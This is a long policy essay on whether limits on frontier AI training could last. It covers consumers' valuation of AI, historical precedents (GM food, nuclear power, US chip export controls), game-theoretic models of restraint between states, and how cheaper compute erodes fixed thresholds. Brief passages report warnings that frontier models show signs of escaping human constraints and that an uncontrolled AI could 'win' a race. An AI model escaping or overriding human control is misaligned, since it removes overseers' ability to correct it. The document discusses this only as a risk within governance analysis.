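Most of these people would not fight very hard to keep AI. The median American user would give up all AI tools for a month for about $11, roughly half the price of a subscription. The average is much higher because a minority value the tools intensely. If 12% of American users would turn down the same offer at $500, that is about 14 million people, many of whom use AI for work. Most complaints about a ban on existing models would probably come from them.

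Restricting something is easier before people use it. GM food had barely reached European shops when opposition took off in the late 1990s, so most shoppers gave up nothing they were used to. In the United States, about seventy reactors were already running by 1979, and they stayed open while the regulator made new ones uneconomic. Germany shut down working reactors, but this took more than two decades and several reversals. A limit on new frontier models would resemble the American case, because people could keep using the existing models.

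### Geoengineering, vaccine trials and the problem of who gains

The nuclear study belongs to an AI Impacts project on "resisted technological temptations". These are cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Heninger investigated three cases, using published figures to estimate the value given up and tracing who stopped each technology and how. GM crops are on the project's list of plausible cases, but nobody there has investigated them.

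The other two cases, geoengineering and human challenge trials, involve much larger sums than nuclear power does. Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. In human challenge trials, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them to find out quickly whether it works. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value forgone at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering. It estimates the loss from not using challenge trials during the Covid-19 pandemic at $1–10 trillion in total, plus between 100,000 and a million lives.

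If governments and firms really had turned down trillions of dollars, AI's $150 billion in revenue would look easy to resist. But a sum that the whole world would gain doesn't tempt anyone in particular. In the geoengineering study, which AI Impacts published under the same title as the nuclear one, Heninger works out what each possible actor would gain:

- A large country would be better off by about $10 billion a year, after allowing for what its existing climate policies already achieve.
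- A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply by building dikes.
- An oil company would gain little and might lose customers in the backlash.

The incentive for the country most likely to act is therefore between a hundredth and a thousandth of the headline figure, and smaller still if acting would also anger its neighbours.

Korzekwa (2023), also of AI Impacts, acknowledges this weakness in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, which draws lessons from the three cases. Korzekwa can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and says the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong restraint is uncertainty about who could capture the value. For example, much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to people who breathed cleaner air. Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by selling their vaccines two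 months sooner, because demand was not changing quickly. Korzekwa still thinks that social norms and regulators' fear of blame held back technologies that some people wanted, and expects norms to matter for AI too.

The vaccine case is the hardest to dismiss, since governments were paying much of the cost of the pandemic and had a strong reason to want it to end. But challenge trials might not have saved as much time as the estimate implies. Researchers had to manufacture a suitable virus and find a safe dose before they could test any vaccine this way. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) traces three major efforts to set up such trials in 2020 and 2021. The British one first infected volunteers in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

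Korzekwa expected AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and the revenue figures since then support this. The cases still show that large social benefits are not enough to get a technology built, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when a few companies can collect tens of billions of dollars each.

### Why Europeans accepted modified medicines but not modified food

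Biotechnology offers a better test, because Europeans reacted differently to two uses of the same technique. British and American regulators approved human insulin from modified bacteria in 1982, and it has since replaced most insulin extracted from pigs and cattle, with little public protest. But consumers revolted against GM food when it arrived in the late 1990s, and most European supermarkets soon removed it from their own-brand products.

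Surveys suggest that usefulness accounted for much of the difference. In 1996, pollsters for the European Commission's Eurobarometer asked people across the European Union whether each of six applications of biotechnology was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments should encourage it. *Europe ambivalent on biotechnology* (Gaskell et al., 1997) reports that medicines and genetic tests had wide support, while GM food had much less. People would tolerate some risk from an application they thought useful and morally acceptable, but those with a moral objection tended to oppose it however useful or safe they thought it was.

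Gaskell and colleagues returned to the question in *GM Foods and the Misperception of Risk Perception* (2004), using a later round of the survey. The data suggested that many opponents paid little attention to risk and rejected GM food because they saw no benefit in it. This makes sense, since the first GM crops saved farmers money on pesticides and labour but offered shoppers nothing they could see or taste. Scientists and companies had assumed that the public exaggerated the risks, and had tried to reassure people.

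Other differences between insulin and GM food complicate the comparison. Patients take insulin because a doctor prescribes it, whereas a shopper might eat modified soya without knowing. GM food also arrived in the same year that the British government admitted a link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in humans, which badly damaged trust in food regulators. A visible benefit did not always keep a GM product on sale. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato paste in 1996, at a lower price than ordinary paste. It sold well, but the shops withdrew it when the wider controversy grew. In 2010, about 70% of Europeans told the Eurobarometer survey that GM food was fundamentally unnatural, and a lower price can't resolve that objection.

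Even medical products met resistance when the benefits and the worries fell in different places. In the 1980s, the German company Hoechst applied to make insulin in Frankfurt using genetically modified bacteria, but local opposition and a court ruling delayed full production until 1998. Meanwhile, diabetics in Germany were injecting imported insulin of the same kind.

Existing AI models are more like insulin than GM soya, because users can tell what the product does for them. A forbidden model is more like the soya, because people can't use it to find out what it would do for them. If Gaskell is right, people might oppose such a model even if they don't think it is especially dangerous. But developers will promise cures, and a patient waiting for one may see the benefit.

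### Whether lobbying and competition set AI apart

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum addresses whether commercial pressure makes the older precedents useless. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Charlie Harrison (2023) looked for past cases in which protesters had helped restrain a powerful technology. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case and found several, including Europe's pause on approving GM crops and Germany's exit from nuclear power.

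A reader objected that none of these campaigns had faced companies willing to spend "potentially dozens of billions of dollars on lobbying", and that policymakers had not regarded any of the technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness. The reader thought AI was more like the railways, and would become easier to restrain only if scientists agreed that it threatened human survival, as they had agreed that chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer.

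Harrison replied that the stakes had been high in the older cases too. The German parliament's 2010 decision to extend the lives of nuclear plants offered their owners about €73 billion in extra profits. The government reversed the extension the following year, after Fukushima, and some of the companies sued for billions. Harrison added that the whole technology industry spent only hundreds of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, and that AI accounted for only part of that. The reader countered with a figure of $957 million for 2023 in the United States alone, which covers lobbying on all issues by organisations that lobbied on AI.

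The German example is good evidence against the claim that large capturable value always defeats restrictions. The plant owners were few and organised, knew what they stood to lose, and had just won the law they wanted. They still lost it within months, and eventually received about €2.4 billion in compensation. But reactors are easier to close than AI is to contain, and their owners could not threaten to move them abroad.

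AI companies have not spent close to dozens of billions on lobbying either, but they have become more active since the exchange. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes AI as a target for millions of dollars of lobbying and mentions Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from its backers. That is tiny compared with the companies' revenue, so they could spend far more if they felt seriously threatened.

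On competitiveness, Harrison pointed out that some Swedish politicians had thought nuclear weapons uniquely important to national security before Sweden gave them up. But Harrison conceded that AI might matter more strategically than any of the historical cases. This is the reader's better argument, and it depends largely on AI's military value.

Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, also from 2023, gives a different reason for doubting that AI's promise would overwhelm regulators. Even if powerful AI would make a country enormously rich, policymakers know only that someone is telling them so, and they have heard similar promises about other technologies. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that reactors would produce 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but they produced about 20%. When a reader suggested that governments had already put AI at the centre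 of their plans, the reply was that a British government strategy mentioned AI 15 times, against 45 for "cyber" and 43 for "nuclear". Word counts are a crude test, but these suggest that AI did not yet have a unique place in government plans.

Policymakers now have much more evidence. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), presented to a Senate committee in June 2026, describes a growing body of randomised trials and other studies on AI in customer support, software development, legal analysis and other work. Legislators can also read the developers' accounts. This weakens Heninger's argument about AI in general, but all the evidence concerns models that people already have. If a law prohibited the next generation of models, legislators would still be relying on forecasts of their value from the companies that wanted to sell them.

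### What a forbidden model would add

Most estimates of AI's worth measure its total value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people about losing every AI tool at once, which is a much larger loss than going without a better one. A limit on new frontier systems would take away only the value they add over existing ones, so the pressure to loosen it should depend on that smaller amount.

The surveys allow a rough estimate of how much better models are worth to consumers. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value that users put on AI rose by $26.50 a month. For the 99 million Americans who already used it at the start, that comes to about $31 billion a year. If better models caused the entire increase, eight months of progress accounted for less than a fifth of the $172 billion total. The true share is probably lower, because people also learned to get more use out of the tools they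 had. Nguyen found that the average value fell slightly between March and July 2026, although developers kept releasing better models. The total grew over those months only because more people used AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no significant difference between what users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would accept. People who used several tools did not value AI more than people who used one. The researchers suggest that the average user finds the tools largely interchangeable, in which case that user would probably not miss a banned model much.

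Businesses may care more, since a model that can finish a harder task might replace a contract or a whole team. Developers have the most to lose. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has about $901 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and expects to incur $452 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current revenue. It could close the gap by selling existing models to more customers, but under a freeze its rivals would catch up and prices would fall. A limit on frontier training could therefore threaten developers while only slightly disappointing most users.

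Barnett has since written an essay challenging the idea that someone can support technology in general and make a single exception for AI. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human labour makes the economy grow about ten times faster. AI would then account for nearly all growth, so stopping it would be like stopping technology as a whole. Barnett therefore compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies.

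The comparison is a strong argument about how much a long pause could sacrifice, but it also suggests that a pause could last. Few people in 1880 had any electrical equipment to lose, and people already had gas lamps and steam engines. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899. A ban in 1880 would have prevented enormous gains, but for years hardly anyone would have noticed. Pressure to lift it would have grown mainly once people could see electrified factories in other countries.

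AI's value may become clear faster than electricity's did, because developers can show what a new model does before they sell it and businesses can adopt it without rebuilding their factories. If growth did rise from 2% to 20% a year in a country that allowed the forbidden systems, after five years its economy would be about two and a quarter times as large as that of a country that started at the same size and kept growing at 2%. Most governments would notice that gap. New models could thus add only modest value for today's consumers and still become overwhelmingly valuable once they can replace most workers.

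A reader of Barnett's essay argued that a pause would cost much less than this because existing AI would keep spreading. Even if AI's basic intelligence stayed at 2027 levels, the reader expected growth to rise comfortably above 5% a year as companies applied AI to robots and other uses. The reader also predicted that robots would replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause. Barnett was confident they would not. He added that most proposals for a pause would restrict the supply of advanced chips, which developers also need to train robots and simulate the situations that robots learn from.

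Neither side offered a model to settle how fast the economy would grow, but Barnett's point about chips matters for how long a restriction might last. A limit on only the largest training runs would still let companies put existing models into robots, offices and laboratories, so voters could keep getting richer while the limit was in force. A cap on chips would also slow those uses and raise the price of services people already rely on, giving many more of them a reason to want the cap repealed.

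## Military value and rivalry between states

A government that forbids a profitable AI system makes its country poorer than it could have been, and voters may accept that. Military power is harder to give up because its value depends on what rivals have. If China built AI that found flaws in American computer systems faster than Americans could fix them, the United States would be less safe even if its own army and economy stayed the same. So a government willing to forgo a system's income may still build it for fear of falling behind. Harrison conceded on these grounds that AI might matter more than the technologies protesters had restrained before.

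### When two states can both hold back

Suppose two states each decide whether to build a forbidden kind of AI. A state that builds gains 2 in income, but each system built also causes each state 3 in expected harm, because an accident would also cause harm across the border. If nothing else mattered, neither state would build, because a state that did would gain 2 and lose 3.

If only one state builds AI, it also gains 4 from its military advantage, and the other state loses 4. If both build it, the advantages cancel out.

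| | **B restrains** | **B builds** |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −7, B gets 3 |
| **A builds** | A gets 3, B gets −7 | A gets −4, B gets −4 |

A now does better by building, whether or not B builds. It gets 3 instead of 0 if B doesn't build, and −4 instead of −7 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both build and get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that stops users from lobbying.

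In this model, a state gains by building whenever the military advantage is larger than the danger minus the income (here 3 − 2 = 1). Mutual restraint is therefore stable if the advantage is small or the danger is large. If the danger to both states from each system were 7 instead of 3, a state that built alone would get 2 − 7 + 4 = −1, and neither would build even if it could do so in secret. Grace made a similar point about AI that would probably destroy its maker. But governments act on the danger they believe in, so both would have to be convinced that the danger is large.

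If they are not, the two states can still deter each other. Suppose they choose each year whether to build, and each will build every year after it catches the other building. A state that cheats then gains 3 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year. Restraint holds if each state values next year at least 43% (3/7) as much as this year. If cheating takes three years to detect, that threshold rises to 75%.

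*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that this kind of deterrence fails for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A nuclear attack is obvious within minutes and the victim can strike back, but a secret AI project can look like ordinary research until it succeeds, and the winner might then be too powerful to punish. A state that pauses risks permanent subordination, which is worse than the sanctions or military strike it would risk by cheating. The essay concludes that no rational state can pause, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is.

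That conclusion depends on how much winning is worth. Suppose states value next year 90% as much as this year, and a state that cheats has some chance of winning permanently after one year. If winning is worth 3 a year, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 52%. If winning is worth 30 a year, a chance of 11% is enough. The essay assumes that winning is worth an astronomical amount, but a commenter pointed out that the AI itself might win, and the cheating state would then lose along with everyone else. The author agreed that this would make cheating a gamble, and worried that the states most willing to gamble would be the ones to break a pause.

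### Tax havens and chips

Barnett compared a country that broke a pause on AI to a tax haven undercutting its neighbours, and thought the country might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

But a country needs very little to become a tax haven. The Cayman Islands, with fewer than 100,000 people, needed only favourable laws and some lawyers to attract money that already existed. A frontier AI developer needs a huge number of advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few governments could therefore cut off the supply of chips to a small country that broke a pause, at least until developers could train dangerous systems with far fewer chips.

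The comparison with tax havens works better for countries that rent out computing power. A Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, so Malaysia can profit from a service that the United States is trying to deny to China, much as a haven profits from helping companies avoid another country's taxes.

Even tax havens have had to give some ground when the large economies agreed. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, and Bermuda, which had never taxed corporate income, began to do so in 2025. That same year, however, the United States weakened the agreement by persuading the other G7 governments to exempt American companies. Similarly, the United States and China are much more likely to break a pause on AI than a small haven is.

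### American controls on AI chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls limit a rival's AI rather than America's own, but they test how long a security restriction can last when it costs a very valuable company a lot of money.

| Date | Change | Who pressed for it | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tighter: the government normally refuses licences to sell top AI chips to China | Biden's security officials | Chinese military use |
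| October 2023 | Tighter: rules cover weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the limit | Biden's security officials | Security |
| January 2025 | Tighter: the AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to most of the world | Biden's security officials | Security |
| April 2025 | Tighter: sales of Nvidia's H20 to China need a licence | Members of Congress and officials | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
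| May 2025 | Looser: officials stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Nvidia and other technology firms | Innovation and diplomacy |
| July 2025 | Looser: H20 sales may resume | Nvidia | Market share |
| November 2025 | Looser: a rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms is on hold for a year | The Chinese government | A trade truce |
| January 2026 | Looser: Nvidia's more powerful H200 becomes eligible for licences | Nvidia | Revenue, market share and security |
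| November 2026 | Tighter: renting chips to Chinese firms abroad needs a licence | The Treasury, the National Security Council and Congress | Security |

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, got much of what it wanted in 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies until mid-May to comply with most of its terms, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule days before that deadline. Its restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China lasted three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by arguing that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. When Trump approved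 sales of the more powerful H200 in December, he asked for 25%.

When the United States extended its controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, China applied pressure by announcing limits on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. The two governments then agreed to suspend their measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) sets out the American side of the agreement.

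The same bureau, part of the Commerce Department, wrote the rule on the H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. An exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders or exceed half the number of the same chips sold in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test the shipments. Although the rule loosened a security control, the bureau listed improving national security as its "primary direct benefit". Almost any decision about AI can be presented as a security measure, so official reasons are a poor guide to why a restriction changed.

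Looser rules didn't lead to many sales. By May 2026 officials had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But a Commerce official told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped, and several large Chinese internet companies later received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. The Pentagon added some of those companies to its list only after they got their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

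In late 2026, the Commerce Department published the rule on remote access. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that it also requires licences for chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

Under the rule, a data centre anywhere needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s. The government said rented chips could help China with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also estimates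 that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. That would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips, about as many as the government had approved for legal sale.

Congress wants stricter controls on chip exports. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove an export measure from the annual defence bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) describes a similar campaign in September 2026 against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which senators had added to the next defence bill. That campaign seems to be failing. On December 3 the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act and two others to the bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). If the bill becomes law, Nvidia will not be able to sell Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China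 for at least 18 months, and companies will have to track advanced chips they ship abroad.

The chips had not become less valuable, so value alone cannot explain why Nvidia won in 2025 and struggled in 2026. The scandal drew attention to the issue, as James Q. Wilson would have expected, and gave supporters of the controls an opportunity. Nvidia also had less business left to defend in China. It had stopped shipping H200s there and told investors to expect no Chinese revenue, although it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

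Economic value has repeatedly loosened the chip controls, sometimes within months, but it has not removed them. A limit on America's own AI might be harder to keep, because fear of China, which helps to keep the chip controls in place, would give Americans a reason to abandon it.

The controls could still make restraint at home easier by giving the United States a lead it could use to slow down. Amodei argues that denying chips to autocracies would let democracies build AI more carefully without being overtaken. But senators cited estimates in November that Chinese frontier AI was only six to nine months behind, according to EconoTimes. A pause that used up that lead would be much shorter than the few years that Carlsmith thinks would be most valuable for safety research.

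### Companies' pledges against military use

Several AI companies once refused military work, and most of them changed their minds within about a year of each other.

- In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies. It said that it wanted simpler rules and that some national security work, such as defending computer systems, fitted its mission. It kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons.
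- In November 2024 Meta made an exception to its own ban for American security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued that America would benefit if its open models beat China's.
- In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, which it had made after employees protested against a Pentagon contract. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its executives, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead it.

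Meta and Google both appealed to rivalry between states, which is also a convenient reason for a company that wants government customers. The direct revenue was small. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, far less than a large developer earns from its other customers. The companies may have cared more about the government's goodwill, and some of their leaders probably believed what they said about democracies.

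A company that limits how the government uses its AI can lose the government as a customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued the government and kept its limits, but a customer that can switch to a competitor so quickly has little need to accept them.

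These pledges were easy to withdraw because they were voluntary. No legislature had to vote, and few people outside the companies could do much to stop it. How soon the companies withdrew them is good evidence of how self-regulation holds up under military pressure, but much weaker evidence of how laws would.

### Restrictions that rivalry creates

Fear of a rival can also lead a government to restrict AI that its own companies find useful. Many American firms use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they are cheap and work well. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They warned that companies would need years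 to remove the models later. Similarly, in September 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, partly to help Chinese chipmakers.

Restrictions on Chinese AI models may last, because American competitors profit from them and few politicians want to defend a rival country's products. But they do little to slow AI down. The House chairs also want America to develop more open models of its own, which would replace the Chinese ones.

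States have occasionally given up their own weapons. Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 after advisers concluded that the weapons were unreliable in battle and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that continued American research would show weaker countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In terms of the two-state table, building offered little advantage, so the United States could stop without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union joined the treaty that followed in 1972, but nobody could check compliance, and it secretly expanded its own programme.

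Sweden studied nuclear weapons from 1945 and gave up the option when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Many of its politicians opposed the bomb on moral grounds, and its generals came to see that paying for one would leave less money for aircraft. Swedish leaders also had reason to expect American help if the Soviet Union attacked. A country loses less by forgoing a weapon if a stronger country will help defend it. Many countries could forgo frontier AI for the same reason, but the United States and China have no stronger country to rely on.

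### British and Chinese statements on keeping control

By late 2026 governments had begun to describe AI as a danger to whoever built it. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always control AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. This commits Britain to holding negotiations but doesn't require anyone to limit an AI system. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI law, so the plan may delay binding rules at home.

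China's state planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The plan is for domestic rules and includes no commitment to other countries that China will slow down. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay without legal force which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

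A government that wants its rivals to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger, so foreigners might dismiss its warnings. The *Qiushi* essay is harder to dismiss than a speech at a summit because the journal's main readers are Chinese officials. If leaders in both Beijing and Washington came to believe that an AI system's builder would probably lose control of it, each would have a reason to hold back regardless of what the other did.

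If states believed only that the danger was serious, they would still need a way to detect cheating on a limit on training. The chip controls are producing some of the tools. Nvidia announced on November 30 that cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for American government audits, according to Faisal. Similar tracking could help verify a limit on training, but China would have to let foreigners monitor its data centres, including those that run on Chinese chips.

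## How cheaper AI weakens a fixed limit without any repeal

Even if China and the United States let each other monitor their largest data centres, a limit on training compute could become less effective without anyone violating or amending it. Better algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed for any given ability, so a model too capable to train legally one year may be legal the next. Cheaper chips also let more people afford the training runs the law allows.

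Political inertia, which usually protects an existing rule, helps the opponents of a fixed threshold because the limit gets weaker every year that nobody acts.

### The threshold calculation

Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP to reach today, and developers need g times less computation each year. After t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Researchers disagree widely about g, partly because companies rarely publish how much computation they use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10, but its individual estimates ran from 2 to 400, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. The Machine Intelligence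 Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI, reaches its high figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by giving subjective weights to different levels of capability.

Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got a gain of about 2.5 times a year, which is near the low end. The main estimate concerns the computation needed to run a model, so it is only a rough guide to training.

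The table starts from a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, which the largest training runs have probably now exceeded. It also shows how many Nvidia H100 chips a developer would need to finish the run in 100 days if each chip managed 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At the start, the developer would need about 29,000.

| Yearly gain (g) | FLOP after 2 years | Chips needed | FLOP after 5 years | Chips needed |
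|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7,200 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 4,600 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 300 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 290 | 10^21 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 × 10^22 | 12 | 3.2 × 10^17 | 1 |

The last figure is absurd, because one chip would finish the run in about 13 minutes. Gains of 50 times a year surely cannot continue for five years, but nobody knows where they would stop. Matthew Barnett used estimates of how much the human brain computes to argue that training human-level AI might eventually take only about 10^24 FLOP.

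A legislature can keep a limit effective for longer by setting it well below the level it considers dangerous. If a dangerous model would need 100 times the computation the law allows, the limit blocks it for five years when g is 2.5, two years when g is 10 and 14 months when g is 50. A margin of that size might last through the short halt that Carlsmith considers feasible, but it would not last through a ten-year halt.

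Developers can also improve a model without training it for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that gives better answers when it has more time to work on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although OpenAI almost certainly trained it with less than 10^26 FLOP. A developer might also use an existing model to write training material for a new one, and the law would have to specify whether that computation counts toward the new model's total.

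### The cost of running a model

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for 0.04 cents. The 13-fold figure does not belong in the formula because it measures the cost of getting answers from a finished model. That cost also depends on chip prices and competition between sellers, so it can fall a long way without the model becoming any cheaper to train.

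The cost of using AI may also be falling more slowly than the headline figure. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculated that prices adjusted for quality fell by only about half in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models generate much more text while working on each task.

Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, the cost of running it matters. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of a few. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A government whose training limit failed would therefore struggle to replace it with a limit on use.

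### Cheaper chips

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that falling hardware prices would make a long pause hard to sustain. The price of computing had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. He thought that if an international ban made hardware ten times as expensive, ordinary progress might undo the increase within about a decade.

Recent progress has been faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would undo a tenfold price increase in about six years. If training also became 2.5 times as efficient each year, the cost of a given capability would return to its old level in less than two years. But three years is a short period for projecting a trend, and there was little improvement until mid-2024. The gains also came during an investment boom, whereas a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would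 shrink the market that pays for better ones. Barnett's estimate of a decade may therefore still be the better guess for hardware alone.

Cheaper chips let more developers reach a threshold counted in FLOP, including developers of models that are no longer unusual, but they don't move any model below it. Critics of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, complained that its threshold of 10^26 FLOP would come to cover such ordinary models. Legislators responded by covering only models that also cost at least $100 million to train. That would have spared ordinary developers, but it would also have exempted a dangerous model once training it cost less than $100 million.

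### American limits on computer exports

The United States had similar trouble with a fixed number in the 1990s, when exporters needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia. At the start of the decade, the government classed any machine above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) as a supercomputer, but by 1997 many personal computers were faster than that. If the government had kept the old definition, it would have been controlling exports of ordinary office computers.

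Presidents kept raising the limit instead. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, counted seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised the threshold almost a thousandfold, to 190,000 MTOPS. When officials announced an increase to 28,000 MTOPS in the Federal Register (2000), they argued that a lower limit could not be enforced because computers up to that level were so widely available. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, Congress reversed some of the loosening after American supercomputers turned up at Russian and Chinese military research centres, but President Clinton relaxed the controls again in 1999.

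The early increases were hard to avoid, because no government can keep track of machines that anyone can buy in a shop. The case for the last one was much weaker. An industry coalition asked for it, and the administration told Congress that computers at the new level would be widely available by early 2002. When GAO contacted the ten companies the administration had named, only one was making such a computer. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability because, officials said, the industry had made its case informally. The State Department argued that buyers could link weaker machines together anyway, but a Pentagon analysis had concluded that linked machines were not as capable. The industry used real technical progress to get the limit raised before ordinary computers had reached the new level.

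Peter Barnett points out that governments would instead need to lower an AI training threshold as methods improved, or dangerous models would fall below it. Each reduction would restrict developers who had been within the law the year before, giving them good reason to oppose it. A legislature could avoid yearly disputes by writing the reductions into the original law. But if g is 10, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 within three years, which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A limit that low would affect many small companies and universities, and each reduction would add opponents.

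### Would progress slow under a restriction?

All these calculations assume that training methods would keep improving at their present rate. Heninger expects progress to slow dramatically under a long pause, because capital and talent would move to other industries. His example is nuclear power, where strict American rules seem to have slowed research worldwide, and countries building reactors today still use reactor types developed before 1970.

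By Tadepalli's estimates, the slowdown could be large. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading laboratories has more than doubled annually. In the model, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient with every doubling of the total research done, and rapid hiring has made those doublings quick. If hiring stopped, and researchers never duplicated one another's work, these figures imply that efficiency would rise about sixfold over the next five years instead of a hundredfold. If nine-tenths of the researchers left, it would rise by only about half.

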